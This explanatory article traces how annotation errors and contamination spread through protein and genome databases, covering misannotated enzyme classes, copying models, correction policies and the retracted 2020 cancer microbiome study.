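These rates are not estimates for whole databases. Each superfamily in the study contains families that have similar sequences but different functions, so software that copies a label from the most similar sequence is especially likely to get it wrong. Schnoes and colleagues say that these families are probably harder to annotate than many others and that their results cannot be generalised to all annotations. They expect similar problems in the many other superfamilies of this kind.

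The cut-off in the fourth test is strict: it is the lowest score of any known member of the family, so a genuine member more distant than any yet studied would fail. Schnoes and colleagues repeated the analysis on NR with two looser cut-offs. One was the highest score of any known non-member, and the other was low enough to admit some non-members. The error rates fell somewhat, but for most families, most of the sequences that had failed the strict cut-off still failed.

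They ignored cautious words such as "putative" and "probable", so a "putative mandelate racemase" counted as wrong if it was not a mandelate racemase. The error rates would be lower if hedged guesses did not count as errors. But they excluded annotations with "-like" or "similar to", because nobody can tell whether these refer to the protein's function or only to its sequence.

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, used a very different method and covered a wider range of proteins. They added errors at known rates to annotations that used Gene Ontology terms, and measured how much worse the annotations became at predicting those of similar sequences. From this relationship they estimated that 28 to 30 percent of the original annotations were wrong. The estimate was 49 percent for annotations based on sequence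 similarity and 13 to 18 percent for the rest. Unlike Schnoes and colleagues, they could not identify the individual records that were wrong, but the gap between the two groups is what one would expect if copying from similar sequences is a major source of error.

### One enzyme class in the laboratory

All these figures come from computational analyses. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021), Rembeza and Engqvist experimentally tested a sample of proteins from a single class, EC 1.1.3.15. They chose this class because it was medium-sized and easy to test. Its enzymes oxidise lactate, glycolate and similar acids and pass the electrons to oxygen, which produces hydrogen peroxide.

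The 2017 release of BRENDA, a database of enzyme properties, had 1,058 different complete sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental evidence or a curated entry based on it. Fourteen of those 17 came from eukaryotes, which include plants and animals, although more than 90 percent of the sequences in the class came from bacteria. Every enzyme known to belong in the class has a particular domain that binds a helper molecule called FMN, but only 22.5 percent of the 1,058 sequences had that domain.

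Rembeza and Engqvist picked 122 proteins that covered the diversity of the class and used synthetic genes to produce them in *E. coli*. Only 65 were soluble, which the test required, so the experiment covered about half of the 122 proteins mentioned in the paper's summary. Those 65 were still spread across the whole class. The researchers tested them with six acids as possible starting materials, using a dye that detects hydrogen peroxide.

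Of the 24 proteins with the FMN domain, 14 worked as expected. Eight of the ten inactive ones lacked at least one of seven amino acids that the known enzymes need, though some of the ten may have been inactive only because they folded incorrectly in *E. coli*.

The other 41 proteins did not have the domain. Six reacted with just one acid, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, whereas true members of the class accept many. Most of the rest showed no activity or gave inconsistent results. Rembeza and Engqvist then tested 22 of the remaining proteins for other reactions, which they chose based on related proteins. In all, they confirmed four activities that do not belong in EC 1.1.3.15. All four enzymes are dehydrogenases, which pass electrons to something other than oxygen.

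The peroxide test is so sensitive that it picked up traces of a reaction with oxygen in enzymes that mainly use other electron acceptors. In a direct comparison by Rembeza and Engqvist, four purified enzymes worked 50 to 100 times faster with another acceptor than with oxygen. With the peroxide test alone, the six proteins that reacted with L-2-hydroxyglutarate might have been mistaken for slightly unusual oxidases.

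The paper's main result is that at least 78 percent of the class is misannotated, which is the share of sequences that lack the FMN domain. This figure extends the findings on 41 tested proteins to about 800 untested ones. The extension is reasonable, because the sequences without the domain barely resemble any known member of the class, but it is an inference. The true share could be higher, because some sequences with the domain may be in the wrong class too. Among the 230 sequences in the main group with the domain, 56 have features typical of related enzymes with other EC numbers.

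By the 2019 release, the class had grown to 1,659 sequences. The number with the FMN domain had fallen by 11, so all the growth came from groups that probably don't belong in the class. One group, whose tested members act on glycerol-3-phosphate, went from 24 sequences to 220. The share of sequences without the domain rose to 87 percent.

Rembeza and Engqvist can only speculate about where the errors started. The first researchers to describe the L-2-hydroxyglutarate enzyme mistook it for an oxidase, which put it in EC 1.1.3.15, and similar proteins may then have received the same label. Other errors may have started with an *E. coli* enzyme that biologists once mistook for a glycolate oxidase and placed in EC 1.1.3.1. That class later became part of EC 1.1.3.15, and the misplaced enzyme would have moved with it.

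If so, it makes sense that overprediction was not the main problem in this class. Most of its mislabeled sequences have no connection to the right superfamily, while by Rembeza and Engqvist's reading that was true of only 3 percent of all the sequences Schnoes and colleagues examined. Once an unrelated enzyme is put in a class by mistake, its relatives will be given the same label, and each of them may closely match the sequence its label came from.

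### A second look with HiFi-NN

Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, ran a newer prediction method on the same class. HiFi-NN uses a neural network to map proteins into a space where those with similar EC numbers lie close together, then gives a new protein the EC numbers of its 20 nearest neighbours. It did not assign EC 1.1.3.15 to 86 percent of the 2017 sequences or to 90 percent of the 2019 sequences. These shares are close to the shares of sequences without the FMN domain.

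Showing that a label is wrong is easier than finding the right one. Rembeza and Engqvist had already run two other annotation tools, HAMAP and eggNOG, on the 2017 sequences, and Ayres and colleagues put the three sets of results side by side. The table shows how many sequences each tool assigned to each function. HiFi-NN annotated 1,411 sequences, more than the 1,058 above, probably because the larger set included duplicates.

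| Function | HAMAP | eggNOG | HiFi-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 1.1.3.15, the existing label | 0 | 292 | 196 |
| L-lactate dehydrogenase | 241 | 79 | 5 |
| D-lactate dehydrogenase | 0 | 69 | 378 |
| L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase | 685 | 2 | 684 |
| Glycerol-3-phosphate dehydrogenase | 0 | 54 | 70 |

All three tools either rejected the existing label or made no prediction for most of the sequences, but their replacement labels differed widely. The close match between HAMAP and HiFi-NN on L-2-hydroxyglutarate is limited evidence for that label, because the two may share a source. HiFi-NN learned from Swiss-Prot's labels, and HAMAP's rules also build on curated UniProt entries. HAMAP's 685 sequences also include some whose enzymes acted on glycerol-3-phosphate in the laboratory. Ayres and colleagues did no laboratory tests of their own.

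### The rest of BRENDA

To find out whether EC 1.1.3.15 was an unusually bad class, Rembeza and Engqvist ran a cruder check on every class in the 2019 release of BRENDA. They grouped near-identical sequences, which left about 5.3 million representatives, and compared each with the most similar sequence in its class that had experimental support. For 17.8 percent, the two sequences were identical at fewer than a quarter of their positions, far too few to assign them the same function with any confidence. Separately, 18.1 percent did not have the same domains as the characterised enzymes in their class.

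Some classes with industrial uses did much worse. Among lipases, which are used in detergents, 54.7 percent of the sequences fell below the 25 percent line, although BRENDA and Swiss-Prot list 141 lipases with experimental support. For cutinases, which can break down plastics, the share was 10.2 percent.

The 18 percent is an estimate of suspicious labels, so the share that are actually wrong could be higher or lower. Unrelated proteins can legitimately share an EC number, some sequences lack a domain only because they are incomplete, and some may have experimental support that neither database recorded. But the check also misses most overpredictions. A false mandelate racemase would pass because it has the right domains and resembles the real ones fairly well. Such errors were the great majority in the families that Schnoes and colleagues studied.

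BRENDA imports its predicted annotations from UniProt, so Rembeza and Engqvist expect similar error rates there. Pop and colleagues think the early warnings about these errors may look overstated in hindsight, given how much biologists have discovered with these databases. Errors may cancel out, be lost in the mass of data, or be caught in follow-up experiments. But they add that such experiments are expensive, and that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically.

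### Why copying raises the share of errors

When pipelines copy one another's results, the share of wrong records grows because new records repeat old mistakes as well as adding fresh ones. If pipelines never copied and made mistakes at a constant rate, the share would settle at that rate.

In 2002, Gilks, Audit and colleagues developed a probabilistic theory of this process and applied it to a simple model of one database. They call the process percolation because errors seep down through chains of copied annotations. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to databases with several levels and examined the quality at each level. Schnoes and colleagues cite both papers as showing that copying can seriously degrade a database that starts with enough errors.

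A much simpler model can show the effect, though it is only an illustration and comes from neither paper. Suppose a database starts with N₀ records, and a share f₀ of them is wrong. Each new record copies the annotation of an existing record picked at random. With probability e, the copying introduces a new error, for example because the two proteins are too distantly related. Wrong annotations stay wrong when copied, and nobody corrects any records.

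Let c(N) be the expected share of correct records when the database has N records. The next record is correct only if its source is correct and no fresh error occurs, which has probability c(N)(1 − e). The share after adding it is

$$c(N+1) = \frac{N\,c(N) + (1-e)\,c(N)}{N+1} = c(N)\left(1 - \frac{e}{N+1}\right)$$

Each new record therefore lowers the correct share by a small factor. Multiplying the factors from N₀ up to N gives, to a close approximation,

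$$c(N) \approx (1-f_0)\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{e}$$

A good database might start with 2 percent of its records wrong. If the fresh error rate is 5 percent, the correct share after thousandfold growth is 0.98 × 0.001^0.05, or about 0.69, so about 31 percent of the records are wrong. The table compares this with a database whose new records copy only from the original ones.

| Growth | Wrong if new records copy any record | Wrong if new records copy only original records |
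|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times | 13% | 6% |
| 100 times | 22% | 7% |
| 1,000 times | 31% | 7% |

The pipeline is equally accurate in both columns. The difference comes from copying labels that were themselves copied, so each new error can lead to others. The initial errors contribute little. Even if the database had started with no errors, 29 percent of its records would be wrong after it grew a thousandfold.

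The share of errors in feature labels written from excerpts does not grow in this way. If the labelling model gets 5 percent of labels wrong, the share is 5 percent whether a site has 50,000 labels or 50 million.

Real pipelines copy from similar sequences rather than at random, so an error spreads among close relatives and seldom reaches other families. This would make some families almost entirely wrong and leave others clean, much as Schnoes and colleagues found. The model also treats the fresh error rate as constant, although it must be higher where families are easy to confuse. If the database had started perfect and grown a hundredfold, a fresh error rate of about 9 percent would be enough to make 40 percent of the newest records wrong, the level that Schnoes and colleagues found for 2005. The rise therefore did not require wildly inaccurate pipelines, though this does not prove that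 copying caused it.

### Correcting the source does not correct the copies

If a curator corrects one of the original wrong records after the database has grown a thousandfold, all the records copied from it, directly or through other copies, are still wrong. In the model, each original record has an average of 999 such descendants by then. The correction also does little for future records, because a new record is far more likely to copy one of the wrong descendants than the corrected original.

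An early correction prevents many more errors. If the curator corrects the record when the database has only doubled, there is on average one wrong copy. The corrected record is then as likely to be copied as the wrong one, so the correction prevents about half of the eventual errors. Once the database has grown tenfold, the same correction prevents only about a tenth.

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a case in which one wrong record caused a prediction method to misclassify a protein. The method assigned the protein, P94598, to EC 1.4.1.4 with a probability of 1, although Swiss-Prot correctly listed it under EC 1.4.1.3. Both numbers refer to glutamate dehydrogenases, which differ in the helper molecules they can use. The mistake came from a similar protein, P95544, which Swiss-Prot listed under EC 1.4.1.4 even though the publication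 its entry was based on supported EC 1.4.1.3. With that record corrected, the method classified P94598 correctly.

The correction worked because the researchers ran the method again. If a database had already stored the wrong prediction for P94598, correcting P95544 would have left that prediction in place.

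## Copied records that cannot be traced to their source

When curators correct a record, they need a list of its copies to correct those too, but sequence databases seldom have one. Researchers have had to reconstruct parts of such lists, sometimes using mistakes so unusual that they show which records were copied.

### A misspelling that spread by copying

Biologists put "putative" before a protein's name when its function is a guess. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, report 99 protein records with the misspelling "Putaitve". They compared the sequences and found that 62 fell into eight families of related proteins. Annotation transfer would produce this pattern, because the software finds a similar protein and copies its description, including any misspellings.

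The typo "Putaitve" is better evidence of copying than a wrong function would be. If two related proteins are both labeled "mandelate racemase", one label may be a copy of the other, but two pipelines could also have made the same reasonable mistake separately, or the label could be right. Nobody has a reason to write "Putaitve", so it is unlikely to have arisen independently in the records of a whole family of proteins. A text search also finds every instance of the typo, whereas finding a wrong function requires knowing the right one.

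How the typo first got into each family is less clear. Six of the eight families came from one genome project, on the fungus *Aspergillus fumigatus*, so a single typist or template may have put it into several families. The other 37 records had few or no relatives in the set. Some of those may be independent typos, since swapping two letters is a common mistake.

Corrections were sporadic. Goudey and colleagues report that by 2022 many of the early records no longer had the typo, but 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq still did. The two counts probably include some of the same proteins, because RefSeq builds its records from those in GenBank and its partner archives. A wrong but plausible function is likely to last longer than this typo, which anyone can find and nobody would defend.

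Promponas and colleagues could trace one wrong protein function to its source because the source record was so unusual. The record, from May 2010, describes a single protein in the fungus *Metarhizium acridum* that combines Nup75, a part of the pores in the cell nucleus, with aconitase, a metabolic enzyme. No other record in the database joined the two, and gene expression data gave no evidence that the gene continues into an aconitase. The most likely explanation is that software assembled the genome wrongly and ran two genes together. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four Nup75 proteins from other fungi entered the databases under the name aconitase, though none of them resembles aconitase. Annotation pipelines had presumably matched the Nup75 half of the 2010 record and copied the name of the other half. Promponas and colleagues found the case while annotating about 3,000 proteins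 by hand, which few groups have time to do.

### Broken genes in bird genomes

Shared mistakes can also point to a common cause. *Quality assessment of gene repertoire annotations with OMArk* (Nevers, Warwick Vesztrocy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that compares a species' proteome, the full set of its proteins, with known gene families. The program counts a protein as a fragment if the protein is less than half the median length for its family. In 234 bird proteomes from UniProt, the median share of fragments was 18.3 percent. In the chicken, which biologists have studied far more closely, the share was 2.4 percent.

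Most of the highly fragmented proteomes came from one annotation pipeline, run by the Bird 10K consortium, and the fragments tended to be in the same gene families. Random sequencing faults would have broken different genes in different birds. Other evidence also suggests that the fragments came from the pipeline, including its use of an old zebra finch annotation in which 20.3 percent of the proteins were fragments. Many of the genes broken in that annotation were also broken in the other birds. In the latest zebra finch annotation, only 0.5 percent of the proteins are fragments.

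*Exploring the molecular basis of neuronal excitability in a vocal learner* (2019), by other researchers, also describes many of the old zebra finch genes as very partial. Sequencing had covered that genome only 5.5 times over, compared with 82 times for the chicken. An earlier project had used chicken, zebra finch and human genes to annotate bird genomes. Its data paper, *Comparative genomic data of the Avian Phylogenomics Project* (2014), warns that gene predictions made this way depend strongly on the quality of the reference genes.

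Nevers and colleagues call this error propagation, because the fragments probably came from the zebra finch. It is also a common-cause error, because one pipeline applied the same flawed reference to many species. That makes it easier to repair than "Putaitve", because rerunning the pipeline with the new zebra finch annotation should fix many of the broken genes at once, without anyone having to trace them one by one.

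### Sentences that outlived their source

Most wrong annotations look normal, with no misspelling or other visible fault. In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) used old UniProt releases to trace such annotations. They split the free-text annotations into sentences, then recorded where each sentence first appeared and which entries had it later. Reuse was so common that TrEMBL's annotations in the May 2012 release contained about 26.7 million sentences but only 8,131 distinct ones.

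Bell and colleagues then searched for possibly stale sentences, which had been removed from the entry where they first appeared but remained in others. They found 8,355, of which 3,835 were still in the May 2012 release. One sentence stated that a bacterial protein might be essential for making lipopolysaccharides, which are components of the outer membrane. Curators removed it from the original entry and added a note that this was an earlier belief, but a second entry kept the sentence for another ten releases, or about three years.

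A leftover sentence may still be correct, because the curators may have only reworded the original, or the change may not apply to the second protein. Bell and colleagues therefore checked 122 of the sentences by hand. They had used some of these to develop their method, so they also reported results for a more systematic sample of 65, taking every hundredth sentence from a list sorted by length.

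| Verdict on the leftover sentence | All 122 | Systematic sample of 65 | Part of the sample still in the May 2012 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| Same meaning, but not updated to match the original | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| Accurate | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| Possibly erroneous | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| In too many entries to check | 15 | 5 | 1 |

About a quarter of the systematic sample was erroneous. The share was lower among sentences still in the database, perhaps because curators had already removed many erroneous ones, but almost a third of the remaining sentences were too uncertain to classify. The verdicts are partly subjective. UniProt's helpdesk reviewed three, agreed with two and could not settle the third. The method also infers copying from identical wording, which is risky for a phrase as short as "secreted in milk".

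As with DAL3, the tracing depended on UniProt's old releases. If a site overwrote its feature labels, it would be impossible to find out which datasets still contained the old ones.

### Citations of records that no longer exist

Tracing would be much simpler if every annotation included its source. GenBank has had a field for this since 2006, but some submitters put the information in a free-text note instead. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial GenBank records and found that 89 million, or 73 percent, had structured information about where their annotations came from, more than earlier work had suggested. But about 10 percent of the 89 million cited a source that was no longer active, because its database had removed it or merged it with another record.

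Goudey and colleagues consider this 10 percent a lower bound on the share of records that missed a correction, because the audit detected only sources that had disappeared. If a curator corrects the function listed in a source record but keeps the record, citations of it still work, so the audit misses the outdated copies. Many records also cited a source without its version number, which left it unclear which version they referred to. The audit also could not detect citations of the wrong source or check the 34 million records without structured provenance.

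A dead citation shows only that readers can no longer easily check an annotation against its source, so the 10 percent is not an error rate. Databases also remove records because they are duplicates, and in those cases the annotation may not have missed any correction.

When one record is generated directly from another in the same organisation's databases, as a protein record is from a gene record, an update to the source usually reaches the copy within the same release. Annotation transfer creates no such link.

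Dead citations have probably become more common since the audit. UniProt recently reduced its main database mostly to reference proteomes, which are chosen to represent each species. *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt* (2026) attributes the change to cheap sequencing, which was filling the database with redundant and poorly studied proteomes. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) counted 125.9 million entries that were last in the main database in 2025 and are now only in UniParc, UniProt's sequence archive. UniProt had marked almost 59 million more for removal. UniParc preserves the sequences but lacks the main database's detailed annotations, so a reader who follows an old citation may have to search the entry's history to learn what function it once listed. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder want UniProt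 to publish a machine-readable list with each release that shows whether each entry was kept, merged or moved to the archive.

### Confidence scores that databases discard

Even with a working citation, a reader cannot tell how good the match was, because databases rarely keep the pipeline's confidence score. An annotation that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one that passed easily.

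The uncertainty grows with each copy. Suppose an annotation passes through three transfers, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, and a wrong annotation stays wrong. The chance that the last copy is correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The last pipeline would still report 90 percent, because it can score only its own match. If the database had stored the earlier scores, the pipeline could have multiplied them. For the same reason, feature labels used to train other labelling models need their scores stored with them.

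Once the scores are gone, researchers can only estimate reliability afterwards. Goudey and colleagues did this for 10.6 million bacterial proteins with EC numbers in GenBank. They compared each one with UniProt proteins that had the same EC number and an evidence code (a standard tag for the type of evidence) for experimental support. There were only about 11,400 such UniProt proteins. For 19 percent of the bacterial proteins, about 2 million, even the closest match was less than 35 percent identical.

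Rembeza and Engqvist had found a similar share in BRENDA, 17.8 percent, but they used a cut-off of 25 percent and a less sensitive measure of similarity, so the agreement between the two figures means little. Goudey and colleagues regard their 2 million proteins as candidates for re-annotation. As with the BRENDA check, the cut-off will flag some proteins whose EC number is right and miss some whose number is wrong.

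As a more thorough remedy, Goudey and colleagues suggest a database that ignores submitters' annotations, relabels every sequence with several pipelines and publishes a confidence score with each result. Regular relabelling would keep records from going out of date, and users could set their own confidence thresholds, but the labels would be no more accurate than the pipelines.

### Who may correct a record

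A biologist who traces an error is often not allowed to correct it. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners are archives, and NCBI, the American centre that runs GenBank, states that only the original authors can alter the records. SI Barcode Network's *Updating Existing GenBank Records* says that anyone else who requests a change must copy in one of the authors and ask that author to authorise it. The archives can drop an erroneous record, such as a contaminated one, from their next release, but INSDC's *Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies*, which all three follow, keep it permanently accessible under its old number. Dropping a record also doesn't change the annotations that others have already copied from it.

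Curators can correct entries in RefSeq and Swiss-Prot. But a correction in RefSeq leaves the original GenBank record unchanged, so a pipeline that searches GenBank can copy the error again.

In a 2008 letter to *Science*, 256 biologists asked GenBank to change how its records are corrected. The letter, Bidartondo's *Preserving Accuracy in GenBank*, argues that relying on authors to make corrections cannot work in the long run, because authors eventually leave the field. The signatories did not think Third Party Annotation, which Percudani and colleagues later used for AllA, solved the problem, because it puts the new annotation in a second record and leaves the original with no warning and no link to the new one. They preferred the system used for museum specimens, where the original name stays on the specimen and later experts add their opinions beside it.

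David Lipman, then NCBI's director, objected that changing people's records wholesale "goes against our idea of an archive" (news quotation in a mailing-list thread, *Proposal to 'Wikify' GenBank Meets Stiff Resistance*, Cowell, 2008). Old records are worth protecting because tracing errors depends on them. But the museum system would also preserve the original annotation, so Lipman's objection applies to overwriting records, not to adding to them.

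Submitters can be slow to correct a record even after they agree to do so. *How Trustworthy Are the Genomic Sequences of SARS-CoV-2 in GenBank?* (2024) describes coronavirus genomes from farmed mink whose records named the European mink as the host, although all farmed mink are American mink. A submitter agreed to correct the error in September 2021, but it was still there in August 2024.

GenBank has made one exception, for bacterial genomes filed under the wrong species. The *Meeting report* of a 2015 workshop proposed that GenBank correct the species name itself, add a machine-readable comment with the evidence and notify the submitter. *Using average nucleotide identity to improve taxonomic assignments in prokaryotic genomes* (2018) describes the resulting procedure. Every day, software compares new genomes with those of type strains, the reference specimens that define each species,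 and taxonomists review every proposed change. Type strains give GenBank an agreed standard for overruling a submitter. Such a standard rarely exists for protein functions, because so few proteins have been tested in the laboratory.

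## Contaminated genomes and the retracted cancer microbiome study

A genome record can have the right species name and still contain another species' DNA. Biologists call this contamination, and it matters most to researchers who identify unknown DNA by comparing it with published genomes. If a bacterial genome contains some human DNA, human tissue can appear to contain the bacterium. A 2020 cancer study in *Nature* made this mistake on a large scale, and other groups built on its data before anyone noticed.

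### How human DNA becomes a bacterial protein

Sequencing machines produce millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads, and software joins overlapping reads into longer pieces called contigs. Many published genomes are drafts made up of hundreds or thousands of unordered contigs. If DNA from people in the laboratory gets into a bacterial sample, the machine sequences it too. The software usually assembles the human DNA into separate small contigs, which the submitter deposits under the bacterium's name.

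An annotation pipeline then looks for genes on these contigs as it would on any others, and may translate human DNA into a protein that no bacterium makes. *Terminating contamination* (Steinegger and Salzberg, 2020) cites a 2019 count by Breitwieser and colleagues of 3,437 such proteins, which came from human repeats (sequences that occur many times in the human genome).

Contamination can produce false proteins that look well supported. Steinegger and Salzberg found 185 nearly identical proteins, 166 of them exactly the same, in bacteria from several distantly related groups. All 185 were on contigs of fewer than 1,000 bases that matched the sheep genome. Biologists who didn't know about the match would normally conclude that a protein so well preserved does something essential.

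Estimates of contamination rates depend heavily on the search method. Longo, O'Neill and O'Neill (2011), in *Abundant Human DNA Contamination Identified in Non-Primate Genome Databases*, searched for a single primate-specific repeat and found it in 492 of 2,749 non-primate databases. Kryukov and Imanishi (2016), in *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, counted only high-confidence cases and found human fragments in 154 of 45,735 genomes.

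Steinegger and Salzberg's program, Conterminator, looks for contamination from any source. It flags a short contig if at least 100 bases of it closely match a longer contig from a different kingdom, such as when part of an animal genome matches a bacterium. It flagged 2,161,746 sequences in GenBank (0.54 percent of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34 percent). (The paper's abstract swaps the two counts.) Even the reference genome of *C. elegans*, a worm that biologists have studied for decades, contained about 4,000 bases of *E. coli*.

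Contamination can also distort reconstructions of evolution. In *ContScout*, Bálint, Merényi and colleagues (2024) found 51,222 contaminating proteins in 844 genomes of animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes. When biologists reconstruct the genes of a common ancestor, a bacterial gene in one contaminated genome can look like an ancient gene that the other descendants lost, so the ancestor seems to have had more genes than it did.

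### Microbial signatures in tumours

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection of sequenced tumours, normal tissue and blood. TCGA's purpose was to study human DNA, but sequencing also picks up DNA from any microbes in a sample. The researchers examined 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer and reported that most types had a distinctive mix of microbes, in the blood as well as in the tumour. The finding raised hopes of a blood test for cancer, and the study was central to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma.

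Poore and colleagues began with the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome. The program Kraken compared these with about 60,000 microbial genomes, many of them drafts, by looking for exact matches of at least 31 bases. The database did not include the human genome, so a human read that TCGA's software had missed could match only a microbe or nothing. They then adjusted the counts for technical differences between samples and trained machine-learning models to recognise each cancer from the adjusted counts. Most of the models were 95 to 100 percent accurate.

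Other researchers became suspicious when they saw which microbes the models relied on. The New York Times (2023) reported that adrenal gland tumours seemed to host a virus known only from shrimp, and bladder cancers seemed to attract bacteria that grow on seaweed.

### Human reads counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalyzed the original reads for three cancers. They compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer, complete human genome and found that samples still contained an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads, depending on the cancer. They removed these reads and counted the microbes again, using a database that included the human genome and, for bacteria, only finished genomes. The table shows the average number of reads per sample in 156 bladder cancer samples for the three genera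 most abundant in the original study.

| Genus | Poore and colleagues | Gihawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The recount used both a better human filter and a better database, so it is unclear from these figures alone how much each contributed. Gihawi and colleagues therefore compared the leftover reads from one bladder tumour with all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes that were public in 2016, and about 1.4 million reads matched. Of those, 98 percent also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database and repeated the comparison, the *Streptococcus* count fell to 10,792.

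A little contamination can produce such large counts because much of it consists of human repeats. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that a single repeat in a bacterial genome can match reads from every copy of that repeat in a human sample. They extended the recount to 25 cancers and compared their counts for 4,550 samples with the original data. Half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high.

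The recount did find microbes where they were expected. Human papillomavirus causes nearly all cervical cancers, and 50 of the 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from it.

Ge and colleagues found similar faults in a 2022 study of fungi in tumours, which shared some researchers with the 2020 study. The 2022 study reported 54,641 reads from the skin fungus *Malassezia globosa* in one blood sample, but Ge and colleagues found only four when they recounted. Nearly all the others matched two short contigs in the published *Malassezia* genome that were human DNA. NCBI removed both contigs in December 2023.

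### How zeros came to identify cancers

The second fault was in the adjustment for technical differences. Several centres had sequenced the TCGA samples with different equipment, so Poore and colleagues used a procedure called Voom-SNM to make the counts comparable. The procedure introduced differences between cancers that were not in the original counts.

The shrimp virus, *Hepandensovirus*, is the clearest example. Of the 17,625 samples in the published data, only one had any reads from it, and that sample had two. None of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had any. Yet after normalisation, 71 of those 79 samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole collection had a value that low or lower.

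A model could therefore classify a sample as adrenocortical carcinoma whenever the value is 3.078874655 or less. (Gihawi and colleagues print the rule with "greater than", but their counts fit only this version.) This rule finds 90 percent of the adrenocortical samples and wrongly picks out fewer than half a percent of all samples. Because this cancer is rare in the collection, about half of the samples the rule picks out are not adrenocortical carcinoma, but a model can use other microbes to narrow them down. No rule based on the original counts could have picked out the adrenocortical samples this way, because those counts were almost all zero.

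Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether such traces were enough to identify cancers in general. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every original count was zero, and replaced the zeros with the normalised values. They trained models for 32 cancers on these values, using the original study's code. The typical model identified 94 percent of the tumours of its cancer and rejected 90 percent of the others. For 14 of the cancers, the models did at least as well as the published ones.

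This is the strongest evidence against the original models, because it doesn't depend on which reads were human. The models could recognise cancers without any information about microbes. The same could happen to a probe trained on another group's labelled texts, if preparing the texts left a trace of the label in them.

Gihawi and colleagues could not pinpoint where the normalisation had gone wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, blame the uneven distribution of cancers among sequencing centres. For example, all the adrenocortical samples came from the University of North Carolina. Suppose one centre sequenced only cancer A and another only cancer B, and every count of some virus was zero. If correcting for centre changes the first centre's zeros to 3.1 and the second's to 3.4, the virus distinguishes the two cancers perfectly, even when the software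 has no information about which cancer each patient had.

### The authors' reply and the retraction

The original team defended its findings in February 2024 with three main arguments, published in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024).

They first pointed out that cancer type was never an input to the normalisation. They accepted that it could in theory have leaked in indirectly, because sequencing centres and hospitals had contributed different mixes of cancers. To check, they trained models on the original and the normalised counts from one centre at a time. Both sets of models performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. This is a sensible check, because differences between centres can't help a model trained on data from only one. But it does not explain the models that worked on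 zeros, and the original counts still included the misidentified human reads.

Their second argument was that contamination was rare. Using Conterminator, they found human sequence in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database (about 1 percent), and their models did about as well without the 145 affected genera. They attributed the lower counts in the recount mainly to the newer human genome, which did not exist when they did the original study. That is a fair defence of their conduct in 2020, but the original counts were still too high, because the reads that the newer genome removed were human. The 1 percent figure is also probably too low. In two other databases, a more sensitive search developed by Sepich-Poore and colleagues found about twice as many contaminated genomes as Conterminator did.

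Finally, they repeated the analysis with stricter filters, including the critics' own method, and could still tell cancers apart. This is their best argument because it doesn't rely on the old counts. But the few microbial reads left after strict filtering may come from the people and laboratories that handled the samples. Ge and colleagues think such contamination is the most likely source of most of the common species they found, many of which live on skin or in the mouth or gut. If different hospitals supplied samples of different cancers, the contamination could differ between cancers too.

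*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that expert reviewers considered the criticism and the reply, and confirmed that some of the paper's conclusions no longer had support. All the authors agreed to the retraction. But according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Rob Knight, who led the study, said through a spokesperson that its major conclusions were true.

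The dispute is about whether most cancers have their own community of microbes, not whether any tumours contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block*, a later review of the field, points to decades of laboratory evidence for microbes in at least a few types of tumour.

### Papers that reused the data

Poore and colleagues published their tables of counts, both original and normalised, so that other groups could study cancer microbes without having to process the reads. Gihawi and colleagues reported that more than a dozen studies had done so, and named 12. Most of the 12 used the normalised data. One used the original counts to compare breast tumours from Asian, Black and white women, so it avoided the normalisation fault but not the misidentified human reads. Another used microbes to predict breast cancer survival, and its model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in very hot water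 around deep-sea vents.

A retraction does not automatically reach the papers that used the data, just as correcting a database record does not update its copies. At least two of the 12 papers now have notices of their own:

- A 2022 paper that predicted survival and response to drugs. In Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), *Retraction Note*, its authors explain that they ran the analysis again with updated methods and could not reproduce their results. They retracted it on 17 September 2025, almost 15 months after *Nature* retracted the original.
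- A 2023 paper on survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer in the shrimp virus example. In December 2024 its journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) advising readers to interpret the results with caution. The authors agreed to analyse their data again.

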